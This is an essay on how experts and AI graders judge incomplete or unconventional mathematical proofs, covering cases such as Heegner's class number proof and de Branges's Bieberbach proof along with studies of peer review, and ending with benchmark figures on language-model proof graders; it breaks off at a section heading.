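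The mathematician Karen Uhlenbeck, a founder of modern geometric analysis, said she had picked up her early attitudes to physics from other mathematicians. When she was an undergraduate, a graduate student told her that physicists had used distributions (a generalization of functions) but understood nothing important about them, and that only a brilliant mathematician could make sense of their nonsense. She realized how much mathematics needs outside ideas only after working on gauge theory, which came from physics. By her account, mathematicians adopted physicists' results but taught their students to look down on physics.

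Labels also depend on the author knowing that something is missing. The historian Jeremy Gray pointed to honest mistakes, in which the author and the referee both wrongly believe that an argument is a proof. As far as he knew, all of Jaffe and Quinn's cautionary tales concerned mathematicians who had done their best to publish correct statements. Gray also warned that people might publish a speculative paper without first trying their hardest to prove its results, even though they were often the people most likely to succeed.

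The mathematical physicist Albert Schwarz found a single label too crude. In 1987 he had conjectured, partly from an analogy, that quantum field theory could produce the Jones polynomial, an algebraic expression that helps to tell knots apart. A year later Witten gave a detailed heuristic argument for it. Jaffe and Quinn's scheme would call both statements conjectures. Schwarz proposed four grades instead:

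- a "pretheorem", for which at least one set of technical details would complete the proof
- a "fact", which has no rigorous proof but which the author considers reliable
- a "statement", whose heuristic argument cannot become a proof without essential new ideas
- a "conjecture", which rests only on analogy, examples and the like

These grades come closer to Jeffrey's proposal that scientists should report probabilities, and the next person can see from them how much work is left. But they do not solve Gray's problem, because an author still assigns them.

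Schwarz thought a proof was worth having even for a result nobody doubted. Gauss had found by calculation that the length of a certain curve agreed very closely with a number obtained by a kind of averaging. He could have computed more digits until a coincidence was as unlikely as he wished. Instead he found a proof, and with it properties of elliptic functions that Schwarz considered much more interesting than the original conjecture.

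The most substantial reply came from William Thurston, one of Jaffe and Quinn's examples. Thurston had shown that a large class of three-dimensional spaces, called Haken manifolds, have a certain geometric structure. Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had never fully published the proof and that his claim had become a roadblock for many researchers. In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (Thurston, 1994), he compared this episode with his earlier work on foliations, which divide a space into layers. He had published important theorems about foliations in the conventional style, and within a couple of years mathematicians were leaving the field because they thought he was finishing it off. With three-dimensional spaces, he put most of his effort into explaining his way of thinking and sent notes to about 1,200 people. Others found their own proofs, and the subject grew.

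Thurston's account is one mathematician's view of two fields, which may have differed in other ways. It still counts against the claim that complete proofs keep a field active and incomplete ones make it decline. He attributed part of the decline in foliations to papers that assumed background few readers had, so a proof can be good enough to publish and still be hard for others to build on.

Thurston also described how much explaining a proof depends on the audience. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the Haken proof to topologists in two minutes but needed an hour for analysts. The reverse was true of other parts, and many parts would have taken anyone present at least an hour to follow. Mathematicians accepted the theorem quickly, relying on the available documents, their experience of Thurston and the opinions of experts he had spent a lot of time with. Their acceptance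 was provisional and based partly on his record, so it would have been much riskier with a stranger's proof.

### What the critics rejected

The table gives five methods that people used before anyone could justify them, and that mathematicians later rehabilitated at least in part.

| Method | Early objection | What users relied on meanwhile | Rigorous justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinitesimals | George Berkeley, 1734 | Agreement with older geometry; success in mechanics | Limits replaced them in the 19th century; Abraham Robinson justified infinitesimals themselves in the 1960s |
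| Divergent series | Augustin-Louis Cauchy, 1821; Niels Henrik Abel, 1826 | Numerical checks; agreement between different ways of summing | Henri Poincaré, 1886; Ernesto Cesàro, 1890; Émile Borel, 1890s |
| Operational calculus | A Royal Society referee, 1894 | Known solutions; physical reasoning | Thomas Bromwich, 1916; later work with Laplace transforms |
| Delta function | John von Neumann, 1932 | Restriction to simple expressions inside integrals; experimental success of quantum mechanics | Sergei Sobolev, 1930s; Laurent Schwartz, 1940s |
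| Replica method | David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick, 1975, about their own result | Computer simulations; a second heuristic derivation | Michel Talagrand proved a central formula in 2006 by other means |

Infinitesimals are quantities smaller than every ordinary positive number but not zero. Berkeley objected that users of the calculus divided by an infinitesimal as if it were not zero, then dropped it as if it were zero. He did not dispute their results, which he suggested were correct because two errors canceled out. Abel thought that most conclusions drawn from divergent series were correct, and wanted to know why. The Royal Society's referee, like Berkeley, objected more to Heaviside's reasoning than to his answers.

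The physicist Paul Dirac used the delta function in quantum mechanics. It is zero everywhere except at one point but encloses an area of 1, which no ordinary function can do. Von Neumann rejected it and built a version of quantum mechanics that made the same physical predictions without it. Schwartz later replaced the function with a rule that takes a smooth function f and returns f(0), which is all that Dirac's calculations needed.

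In the replica method, the result itself was partly wrong. Physicists studying disordered magnets wanted the average of ln Z, where Z is a sum over all states of the magnet. They used the identity

ln Z = lim (n → 0) of (Zⁿ − 1)/n

and calculated the average of Zⁿ for whole numbers n, which corresponds to n copies, or replicas, of the same magnet. They then let n shrink to zero, although values at whole numbers do not settle what happens in between. Sherrington and Kirkpatrick's calculation gave a negative entropy at low temperatures, which is impossible for a magnet with a finite number of states. Giorgio Parisi found a better way to take the limit a few years later. Talagrand's proof confirmed Parisi's formula for the standard model, but it did not justify the replica calculation.

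In the first four cases, the critics mostly rejected the justification but not the results, and they were often right. Berkeley had found a real gap, and a verifier who refuses to call an incomplete argument a proof has not falsely rejected it. The later justifications did not show that the original arguments had been complete, since limits replaced infinitesimals for most purposes and distributions required new concepts. The cases are better evidence that a method can be worth using even when a strict verifier correctly says that nobody has justified it yet.

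The critics' refusals also did limited harm because they could not stop others from using the methods. Mathematicians in continental Europe went on using infinitesimals, engineers used Heaviside's operators, and physicists used the delta function and replicas. Many of these users could test their answers against measurements. Jaffe and Quinn point out that string theorists had no such tests and had come to depend on mathematicians for reliable facts about the structures they studied. Glimm replied that mathematicians who wanted to speculate more would need new sources of objective data, including computer experiments. There are far fewer ways to check an unjustified argument that is useful only inside pure mathematics, and its supporters may have no one else to take it to if mathematicians refuse it.

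### A selected sample

The table includes each method because it later succeeded, so it can't show that unjustified but useful methods usually turn out to be sound. Suppose, using invented figures, that mathematicians had tried 100 unjustified methods, of which 20 were sound, and that historians remembered 18 of the sound methods and four of the others. Then 18 of the 22 remembered methods (about 82%) would be sound, compared with only 20% of all the methods tried.

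The table also can't show that the users' safeguards worked. Agreement with known results is good evidence for a method only if unsound methods usually disagree with those results, and we would need a list of failed methods to check that.

A similar problem came up in a 1994 online discussion, where one participant claimed that theorems with faulty proofs had always turned out to be true, and that nobody had met a false theorem on which other theorems depended. Another asked whether this was a selection effect, since people forget false proofs of false statements. In *False theorems in print?* (1994), the number theorist Barry Mazur answered that it should be hard to forget a whole theory that had collapsed. But he added that mathematicians remember only a tiny part of past work, good or bad, so they would hardly notice having forgotten the bad.

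Mazur also gave an example of an error that did not spread. Ugo Morin had published a paper claiming that all smooth cubic fourfolds, a type of four-dimensional geometric object, have a property called rationality. Mazur and Joe Harris realized that the paper must be wrong, and one of Harris's students found the error. Gino Fano had often cited Morin's paper in later work, but only the correct part. Perhaps Fano had noticed the problem or was just lucky. Either way, a search for theorems that failed because of Morin's error would not find Fano's work, so counting failed theorems understates the number of errors.

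*Re: Errors in Mathematics* (Mumford, 1994) answered the question about selection with the Italian school of algebraic geometry, a case that mathematicians do remember. The school produced deep results for some 50 years and "then went to pieces".

### The Italian school of algebraic geometry

The Italian school's greatest achievement was a classification of algebraic surfaces, which are the two-dimensional shapes that polynomial equations define. The school's three leading members were Castelnuovo, Federigo Enriques and Severi. Castelnuovo compared their procedure to that of an experimental science. They constructed many surfaces, guessed properties that all surfaces should have, and tested the guesses on new examples. If a guess held up, they looked for a proof. These safeguards were much the same as the ones that users of the rehabilitated methods relied on, and they worked well for decades.

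Geometric intuition played a large part in these methods, and it was hard to pass on. De Toffoli and Fontanari repeat a story told by Enriques's student Fabio Conforto. On a walk, Conforto said he could not see why a certain statement was true. Enriques thought it evident, although the two of them had tried and failed to prove it. He pointed his stick at a little dog on a window sill and said that, to him, it was as if Conforto could not see the dog. If Enriques was right, Conforto was a verifier who lacked the necessary skill, but Conforto had no way to tell whether Enriques was right.

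The clearest example of the school's trouble is the history of what its members called the fundamental theorem of algebraic surfaces, which gives the dimension of a space associated with each surface. *Recalcitrant Disagreement in Mathematics* (De Toffoli and Fontanari, 2023) reconstructs the dispute about its proof. Enriques published a proof in 1904 and Severi another in 1905, and geometers accepted them for about 15 years. In 1921 Severi pointed out that both relied on an assumption that had been proved only in some cases.

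Poincaré had already proved the theorem in 1910 with methods from analysis, but Enriques and Severi still wanted a proof within algebraic geometry. Beniamino Segre, a former student of Severi's, published one in 1938, but it could not be repaired. Enriques and Severi each published a new attempt in 1942, and neither was correct. Ciliberto and Sallent Del Colombo (2018) write in *Francesco Severi* that Severi's answers in the dispute added errors to errors. David Mumford finally gave an algebraic proof in the 1960s, using Alexander Grothendieck's theory of schemes.

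Severi also published false statements. According to *Italian school of algebraic geometry*, he claimed in 1946 to have proved that a surface of degree six in three-dimensional space has at most 52 nodes, which are a kind of singular point, but the Barth sextic, a surface of that degree, has 65. By the 1940s, mathematicians elsewhere were unsure which of the school's results they could trust, and Mumford credits Oscar Zariski and André Weil with sorting them out.

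De Toffoli and Fontanari argue that the school declined because it accepted proofs as rigorous when they were not. They use the philosopher Kenny Easwaran's norm that a proof should be detailed enough for any counterexample to lead back to the faulty step. Alfred Kempe's false proof of the four-color theorem (that four colors are enough for any map) met this standard. Percy Heawood found the error 11 years after Kempe published the proof, and nobody disputed the error afterward. When an argument has large gaps, people can keep disagreeing about whether a missing step is routine or fatal.

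They don't blame speculative methods as such. Castelnuovo had used them too, but he had said which of his principles were unproved. Enriques warned readers of his last book about its less certain parts. Severi presented conjectures as theorems and built theories on them, and his powerful position in Italian mathematics made it easier to publish and teach doubtful results. This contrast supports Jaffe and Quinn's case for labels, but the history also supports Gray's warning, because authors cannot label a gap that nobody has noticed. Severi seems to have believed many of his proofs, and the mistaken proofs of 1904 and 1905 had convinced other people as well.

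The distrust that followed also did harm. In 1945 Enriques wrote that his earlier proof was "substantially right, even if it is not rigorously complete". As a student, Mumford had assumed that the Italians were irrevocably stuck. After learning Grothendieck's theory, he saw that Enriques had found the key idea, and in 2011 he credited him with a nearly complete geometric proof, although Enriques had no idea how to make the definitions precise. Severi had been just as confident about arguments that nobody could repair. A skeptical reader in 1945 had good reason to accept neither man's proof, but would have lost Enriques's key idea by discarding both.

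### When rigor is worth its cost

If mathematicians had demanded modern rigor in 1700, they would have had to give up most of calculus, since nobody then had the concepts that later justified it. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Nature of Mathematical Knowledge* (1983) that making a method rigorous is worthwhile when the lack of rigor prevents mathematicians from solving the problems they care about. On this view, the continental mathematicians of the 18th century were right to continue despite Berkeley's objection, because they were still solving problems with their methods and rarely got wrong results. By the 1820s, mathematicians were working with series of sines and cosines, and without exact definitions of convergence and continuity they could not tell which operations on these series were valid.

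An advantage of Kitcher's test is that people can apply it before they know whether a method will be justified. They can check whether results obtained in different ways still agree, and whether people who disagree about a result have a way to settle it. But the test can reveal a problem too late. The proofs of 1904 and 1905 caused no visible trouble for about 15 years, while other geometers built on them. The test also depends on someone looking for problems. Severi found the gap in 1921 by rechecking proofs that his colleagues already accepted, including his own.

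## Correct work that human experts turned away

The critics of infinitesimals and the delta function were right that nobody had yet justified those methods. Experts have also turned away individual proofs that needed little or no new mathematics to justify them. Kurt Heegner's 1952 solution to a problem that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss is a well-documented example. Number theorists generally discounted it until the late 1960s.

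### The class number one problem

A whole number splits into primes in only one way, but some larger number systems lack this property. Among numbers of the form a + b√−5, where a and b are whole numbers, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors splits any further. The class number measures how far a system is from unique factorization, and equals 1 when factorization is unique.

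Mathematicians had long known nine systems with class number one, built from the square roots of −1, −2, −3, −7, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163. The last of them explains why x² − x + 41 is prime for every x from 1 to 40, a pattern Leonhard Euler noticed in 1772. The conjecture that there is no tenth system comes from Gauss's *Disquisitiones Arithmeticae* of 1801. Goldfeld (1985) points out in *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields* that Gauss's own definitions led to an easier version of the conjecture, which Edmund Landau proved in 1902.

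In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that there is at most one more system. Mathematicians doubted Heegner's argument, though they had good reason to expect that his conclusion was true, because a tenth system would have made the generalized Riemann hypothesis false.

### Heegner's argument

Booher, in *Modular Curves and the Class Number One Problem*, gives a modern version of the proof. Elementary results settle every case except the square roots of −p, where p is a prime that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 8. Suppose that the system built from √−p has class number one. The German mathematician Heinrich Weber had studied certain functions whose values, at numbers related to √−p, satisfy simple polynomial equations. Let α be one of these values. Weber's theory leads to two facts:

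- α is a root of t³ + at² + bt + c, where a, b and c are whole numbers.
- α⁴ is a root of t³ − γt − 16, where γ is a whole number that identifies the system.

Moving the odd powers to one side of the equation for α and squaring gives an equation for α². Doing the same again gives an equation for α⁴, and its coefficients have to match the ones above. This makes c equal to 2 (after replacing α by −α if necessary). If x = −a/2 and y = (b − a²)/2, the other conditions reduce to

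2x(x³ + 1) = y²

Only six pairs of whole numbers satisfy this equation, and each pair gives one value of γ.

| x | y | γ | System built from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | √−3 |
| −1 | 0 | −96 | √−19 |
| 1 | 2 | −5,280 | √−67 |
| 1 | −2 | −32 | √−11 |
| 2 | 6 | −640,320 | √−163 |
| 2 | −6 | −960 | √−43 |

All six systems were already on the list. The elementary results account for the other three, so there is no tenth.

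A patient reader can check the algebra without knowing anything about Weber's functions. The hard part is the claim that a, b and c are whole numbers, which comes from Weber's theory.

### Why readers doubted it

Heegner (1952), in *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, did not set out the argument this clearly. He used four auxiliary functions and simply claimed that two of them take whole-number values where he needed them to. In a second review of the paper, written for the database zbMATH in 2011, the number theorist S. J. Patterson said that Heegner seems to have regarded such questions as routine, but that they were the main obstacle for his readers.

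Bruno Schoeneberg, who reviewed Heegner's paper in 1954 for the German journal *Zentralblatt*, summarized the result and added that he could not understand the proofs in several places. Morgan Ward reported in *Mathematical Reviews*, without objection, that Heegner had proved the result. In Patterson's view, neither reviewer made much effort to follow the details.

Schoeneberg had only said that he could not follow the proofs, but within a decade people were saying that Heegner was wrong. Stark (2007) recalls in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* that he came across Heegner's paper in 1963, while working on his doctorate. That year, mathematicians at a conference in Boulder reaffirmed the view that Heegner was wrong. Stark calls this fortunate for him, "if not for mathematics", because it let him graduate with a thesis on a problem that still counted as open. Birch (2004) writes in *Heegner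 Points* that he first saw the paper in 1966, after others had told him it was wrong.

Few readers had the background to judge Heegner's paper. Birch writes that mathematicians lost interest in modular functions, the subject of Weber's book *Algebra*, so completely that for half a century most of them hardly knew the theory had existed. By 1952, he says, nobody knew the book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. Birch also calls the paper's style "amateurish and rather mystical". Patterson adds that Heegner wrote tersely, in sophisticated German with many outdated terms, so mathematicians elsewhere depended on German specialists to judge the paper. Patterson is less forgiving than Birch and holds a small group responsible, Max Deuring, Carl Ludwig Siegel and the school of Helmut Hasse, all of whom commented on the paper after 1966.

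Heegner lacked the standing that might have persuaded mathematicians to examine his paper sooner. He had worked in electronics for years before turning to mathematics around 1933. Birch and Goldfeld describe him as a schoolteacher, while Patterson writes that after the war he had no independent income and seems to have lived in considerable poverty. He was seriously ill around 1950, probably from a stroke, and was 58 when the paper appeared. Patterson cautiously suggests that leading German mathematicians might have put more effort into the work of an established figure.

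The skeptics also had a better reason for doubt. Heegner's proof relied on the theory of complex multiplication, which describes the special values of Weber's functions, and Schappacher (1998) documents several mistakes in the literature on that theory. David Hilbert made a slightly wrong conjecture. Rudolf Fueter's 1903 thesis, which Hilbert advised, was also mistaken, even though Teiji Takagi's 1901 thesis had already given counterexamples.

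Earlier applications had mostly needed less of the theory, or had given formulas that people could check in other ways. According to Patterson, Heegner was the first to use its full force to solve an open problem in number theory. His readers therefore had no independent way to check his answer and had to decide whether to trust results that nobody had tested so severely.

Such doubts justified saying that Heegner had not yet shown the result, but not that he was wrong.

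### Whether the proof had a gap

Alan Baker and Harold Stark each solved the problem again in 1966. Baker used an entirely different method, which reduced the problem to a finite computation. Stark's proof ended with the same equations as Heegner's, but Stark disputes the common claim that the two proofs are the same. The new proofs gave number theorists a reason to read Heegner properly, though they did not show that his argument was sound, since a faulty argument can have a true conclusion.

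According to Stark, critics usually complained that Heegner had relied on an unproved conjecture of Weber's. The conjecture states that for certain numbers d, the value of a particular function f at √d lies in a particular small number system. Stark writes that the charge was "absolutely false" for the class number proof, although Heegner had used the conjecture in unrelated parts of the paper. In Booher's version, the proof needs only f(√−p)² to lie in the system, which is a weaker statement that can be proved. Birch later proved the full conjecture.

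Birch had to read Weber before he could judge Heegner's proof, and his German was poor. By the end of 1967 he had decided that the proof was right and followed from results in Weber's book. Deuring published his own account in 1968, and Stark published *On the "Gap" in a Theorem of Heegner* in 1969. All three showed that a short argument about number systems removes the need to analyze the four auxiliary functions that had confused readers.

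Writers describe the state of Heegner's original proof in slightly different ways. Birch says Heegner solved the problem "correctly but over succinctly". Stark, more guardedly, says Heegner's method could "at the very least" become a completely valid proof. Goldfeld writes that the paper contained some mistakes, and lists Deuring as having filled a gap. Patterson thinks some of the skepticism was justified.

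Heegner's class number argument most plausibly contained no fatal error but left out the justification for one step, which very few readers could supply. Birch, Deuring and Stark supplied it without new theory. Schoeneberg was therefore justified in reporting that he could not follow the proof, but the verdict at Boulder was a false rejection.

Heegner died in early 1965, before anyone had vindicated him. Number theorists now credit him with the result. For example, Caeiro and Darmon (2025) attribute it to Heegner, Baker and Stark in *The Heegner–Stark theorem and Stark–Heegner points*.

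Heegner's paper also dealt with congruent numbers, and the neglect of that work may have been a greater loss than the 14-year delay in settling Gauss's conjecture. A congruent number is a whole number that is the area of a right triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. For example, 5 is the area of the right triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves a remainder of 5 or 7 when divided by 8 is a congruent number. He did this by constructing points with rational coordinates on elliptic curves, which are curves defined by certain cubic equations.

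Nobody disputed this part of the paper, and Birch considers it clearly correct. But people who set the paper aside because of its disputed argument missed a valuable new method in this part, and nobody else at the time noticed it either. Birch and others later developed the method into the theory of what they called Heegner points. In 1983 Benedict Gross and Don Zagier proved a theorem about these points which, combined with earlier work by Goldfeld, reduced Gauss's problem for every class number to a finite amount of computation.

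### De Branges and the Leningrad seminar

Louis de Branges of Purdue University met similar doubts in 1984, when he announced a proof of the Bieberbach conjecture. It concerns functions of the form

f(z) = z + a₂z² + a₃z³ + …

for complex numbers z of absolute value less than 1. In 1916 Ludwig Bieberbach conjectured that if such a function never takes the same value twice, then |aₙ| ≤ n for every n. By 1984 mathematicians had proved this only for n up to 6.

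Specialists had several reasons to hesitate. The proof came at the end of a book manuscript of more than 350 pages. It used de Branges's theory of function spaces, which few people working on the conjecture knew. He had also announced results that turned out to be wrong, including a 1964 proof, with James Rovnyak, of a well-known conjecture about linear operators. An author's record is fair evidence about whether a new proof is correct, but it doesn't show where a mistake might be.

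Different people checked different parts of the proof. The last step required that certain sums of Jacobi polynomials, a classical family of functions, never be negative. Walter Gautschi, a numerical analyst at Purdue, tested many cases by computer and then telephoned Richard Askey, an expert on such functions. Askey recognized the statement as a theorem he and George Gasper had published in 1976.

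Checking the rest of the proof required readers who knew the conjecture well. De Branges found them in Leningrad, where he spent part of the spring of 1984 and presented his work to a seminar on geometric function theory. He had proved an inequality about the coefficients of log(f(z)/z). Isaak Milin, a member of the seminar, had proposed this inequality in 1971 and shown that it would imply Bieberbach's conjecture.

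The seminar worked through the argument with de Branges, confirmed it and helped him recast it without most of his own theory. The new version used Charles Loewner's 1923 equation, which embeds f in a family of functions that changes gradually over time. De Branges showed that a weighted version of Milin's sum could change in only one direction along this family, which gives the inequality. The proof he published in *Acta Mathematica* in 1985 is 16 pages long.

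Both proofs gained acceptance after people with the right background examined them, and restating them in more familiar terms made them easier to accept. Birch spent more than a year acquiring that background, while the Leningrad group already had it. De Branges could also answer questions in person, whereas Heegner's readers had to reconstruct what he meant. They might never have tried if Baker and Stark had not solved the problem in other ways.

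De Branges was right about Bieberbach's conjecture, but he later claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis that other mathematicians did not accept. In 2000 Brian Conrey and Xian-Jin Li showed that conditions central to his approach fail for the functions in question. Skeptics who made it a rule to believe de Branges would therefore have been wrong about his later work. We also cannot use two famous vindications to estimate how often experts reject correct proofs.

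### How far mathematicians agree about a proof

Referees do not usually check a proof line by line. The philosopher Line Edslev Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers, and reported the results in *On the Nature and Role of Peer Review in Mathematics* (2017) and *Acceptable Gaps in Mathematical Proofs* (2020). The mathematicians tended to look for the main ideas and check the details where something seemed suspicious. They accepted a gap if they could see how to fill it.

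These interviews describe how referees say they work and don't measure how often they make mistakes. But they suggest why readers who knew Weber's book might have found Heegner's omission acceptable, while others might have thought it fatal to the proof.

Mathematicians can disagree even about elementary arguments. Inglis, Mejía-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On Mathematicians' Different Standards When Evaluating Elementary Proofs*, asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a short argument that the integral of 1/x is ln x. The argument starts from the usual formula for the integral of xᵏ, lets k approach −1, and exchanges a limit and an integral without justification. About 27% called it valid, and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept it.

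The researchers then showed the mathematicians who had accepted the argument a reason others had given for rejecting it. Most kept their verdict, so they had not simply overlooked the problem. The theorem is true and the exchange can be justified, so the two groups disagreed about how much an author may leave out, and it is hard to call either group mistaken. The study measured differences in strictness among readers who had no difficulty with the mathematics. It used only one argument, so the 27% is weak evidence about proofs in general.

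In *On Mathematicians' Disagreements on What Constitutes a Proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about a wider selection of five arguments, including one that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer. The mathematicians agreed strongly that the conventional proofs were valid but disagreed about the visual and computer-assisted ones. They also knew that many of their colleagues might judge these differently. Five arguments are still a small sample, but the pattern suggests that agreement depends on the type of inference. A journal's referees will probably reach much the same verdict on a conventional proof, but the verdict on an unusual one may depend on which referee the editor picks.

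### Whether reviewers mark down novelty

Larger studies of reviewers come mostly from grant competitions and scientific journals. They can measure how novelty affects a score, but they usually lack an independent check on whether the work is correct. So a low score for a novel proposal might be a mistake or a sound judgment that the project would fail.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues report an experiment they ran in a real grant competition at a medical school. They randomly assigned 150 research proposals among 142 expert reviewers, producing 2,130 scores. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its pairs of medical keywords had never appeared together in earlier publications. Highly novel proposals received lower scores, as did proposals close to the reviewer's own field.

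The result about closeness is fairly convincing because reviewers were randomly assigned, so those near to and far from a field scored the same proposals. The result about novelty is less convincing, because randomly assigning reviewers does not ensure that novel proposals are as good as conventional ones in other respects. Some of the novel proposals may have been less feasible.

Heegner's proof needed a reader who knew Weber's theory, but the harsher scores from close experts show that expertise does not always make people more generous. Someone who knows a field well can fill in a missing step, but can also think of more ways for a plan to go wrong.

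Criticism can also spread from one reviewer to another. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two further experiments with 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. After scoring a proposal, each reviewer saw scores that supposedly came from other reviewers and could then change their own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing harsher ones than they raised them after seeing kinder ones. Those who saw low scores also focused more on finding weaknesses. Similarly, Birch had heard that Heegner's paper was wrong before he saw it. We cannot tell from the experiments whether the reviewers' scores became less accurate, because the harsher scores could have alerted them to real weaknesses.

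Journals do not show the same penalty for novelty. *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) covers 20,538 manuscripts submitted to the biology journals *Cell* and *Cell Reports*, and 6,785 submitted to 47 physics journals. The researchers called a manuscript novel if it cited unusual combinations of journals. The acceptance rate was 6.5 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth of submissions than for the least novel fifth. For manuscripts that also drew on many conventional combinations, the corresponding difference was 16.3 points.

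This is good evidence that reviewers don't dislike everything new. But some authors may never send their strangest work to these journals. A paper can also combine distant subjects while using standard methods that any referee can check. Heegner's paper, by contrast, applied forgotten methods to a famous problem.

*Measuring the Effectiveness of Scientific Gatekeeping* (Siler, Lee and Bero, 2015) traced 1,008 manuscripts submitted to three leading medical journals, 808 of which were eventually published. Papers with better reviews generally received more citations, and papers that editors rejected without review received fewer than those they sent to reviewers. But the three journals had rejected the 14 most cited papers, 12 of them without review.

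That result sounds worse than it is. The journals accepted only about 6% of submissions, so picking the same number of published papers at random would have missed all 14 about a third of the time. Citations also measure attention, and a highly cited paper can be wrong. The study is better evidence of how rejection affects authors. Most of those rejected found another journal, so they usually lost time and prestige, but their work was still published.

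Another set of reviewers may well decide differently, because much of the variation between reviewers is arbitrary. In 2014 the organizers of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, sent 166 submissions to two separate committees, which disagreed about whether to accept 26% of them. The organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 submissions, and the committees disagreed about 23% (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*). Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other would have rejected about half. But the experiment cannot reveal mistakes that both committees make, such as rejecting a sound type of reasoning that no reviewer knows.

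Researchers can separate reviewers' preferences from the quality of the work by sending out two versions of one paper. Emerson, Warme and colleagues (2010) did this in *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* with an invented report of a medical trial. The methods were identical, but the treatment made a difference only in the positive version. Among the 210 reviewers for two orthopedic journals who returned reports, 97% of those who read the positive version recommended publication, compared with 80% of those who read the other. Reviewers of the positive version also gave the identical methods section a higher score.

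Emerson and colleagues tested reactions to a disappointing result rather than an unfamiliar argument, but their design could be adapted to proofs by giving referees the same valid argument in familiar and unfamiliar terms. They also planted errors in both versions of their paper. Reviewers of the negative version found about twice as many, so the reviewers more inclined to reject the paper had also read it more carefully.

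## How often AI graders and overseers reject correct reasoning

Researchers can test a language model as a grader by giving it proofs that experts have already judged, then counting how often it rejects correct proofs and how often it accepts incorrect ones. It is harder to measure how often human referees reject correct proofs, because nobody keeps a list of which rejected proofs were correct.

Kong and colleagues did this with 888 proofs that language models wrote for undergraduate and doctoral qualifying-exam problems. The table gives results for eight of the graders. The last column is calculated from the other two, using the same bell-curve assumption as before.

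| Grader | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Sensitivity (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest reasoning setting) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 1.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 66.9% | 65.0% | 0.8 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 80.8% | 63.1% | 1.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 91.5% | 55.2% | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 1.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 1.5 |

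GPT-5.5 rejected about one in five valid proofs, while Claude Opus 4.8 rejected about one in 28 but also accepted 62% of invalid proofs. The two models were about equally good at telling valid proofs from invalid ones, and differed mainly in how strictly they graded.

Which model grades more accurately depends on the share of submitted proofs that are valid. If half of 1,000 proofs are valid, GPT-5.5 would make about 240 mistakes and Opus 4.8 about 330. If 90% are valid, GPT-5.5 would make about 217 mistakes, mostly by rejecting valid proofs, and Opus 4.8 about 95.

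The test is somewhat unfair to lenient graders because a proof counted as valid only if the experts found no errors, even easily fixed ones. For example, one proof that the circle has the shortest perimeter for a given area contained a small slip about the direction of a normal vector. It also had a fatal error, since it never showed that a shortest curve exists. Even without the fatal error, the slip would have made the proof count as invalid, and the test would have counted a grader's sensible decision to accept it as a false acceptance.

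The instructions may also have encouraged graders to be strict. Graders were told to accept any sound alternative method, but to judge conservatively when a step was plausible and under-justified. All the models had the same instructions, so the instructions cannot explain the differences between them.

### What strict graders object to

Kong and colleagues classified 94 of GPT-5.5's 95 false rejections as over-strict. In their example of this type, a grader rejected a valid proof about a system's stability because it used a standard linear approximation without repeating the routine derivation. Intern-S2-Preview, a much smaller model, made only 17 false rejections, but five of them came from misreading a convention. In the example for this type, the grader rejected a proof that built the Borel sets from closed intervals instead of open ones, although both give the same family of sets.

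GPT-5.5 objected to harmless omissions but also overlooked harmful ones. It accepted 112 invalid proofs, and in 51 of them the error it missed was an unjustified logical leap, which suggests that its problem is not simply reading too carefully. The referees Andersen interviewed accepted a gap when they could see how to fill it, but GPT-5.5 was evidently unreliable at judging which gaps someone could fill.

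The steps a proof may omit also vary by subject. *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared seven AI judges with human experts on more than 1,300 proofs of university-level problems, scored from 0 to 1. In complex analysis, DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts. The researchers attribute this to contour integration, a standard technique in which experts let writers skip familiar steps. In combinatorics, the judges were often too generous, and Llama 4 Maverick scored proofs 0.36 too high on average.

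Most of these judges wrongly accepted proofs far more often than they wrongly rejected them. Gonzalez and colleagues counted a score of 0.9 or more as a pass. DeepSeek-V3, the harshest judge, failed 12.3% of the proofs the experts had passed, but it also passed 39.6% of the proofs they had failed. Llama 4 Maverick passed 74.8% of the proofs the experts had failed.

A grader given more information can make more balanced errors. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) built ProofGrader from OpenAI's o3 model. It scores solutions to competition problems from 0 to 7, using a reference solution and a marking scheme, and takes the median of five runs. In 50 solutions on which some runs had missed the expert's score by at least two points, the researchers found over-crediting (10.8%) about as often as under-crediting (12.2%). When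 ProofGrader gave too little credit, it had usually penalized an early slip in an otherwise correct proof, counted one flaw twice or demanded justification for tiny steps.

### Why stronger provers made stricter graders

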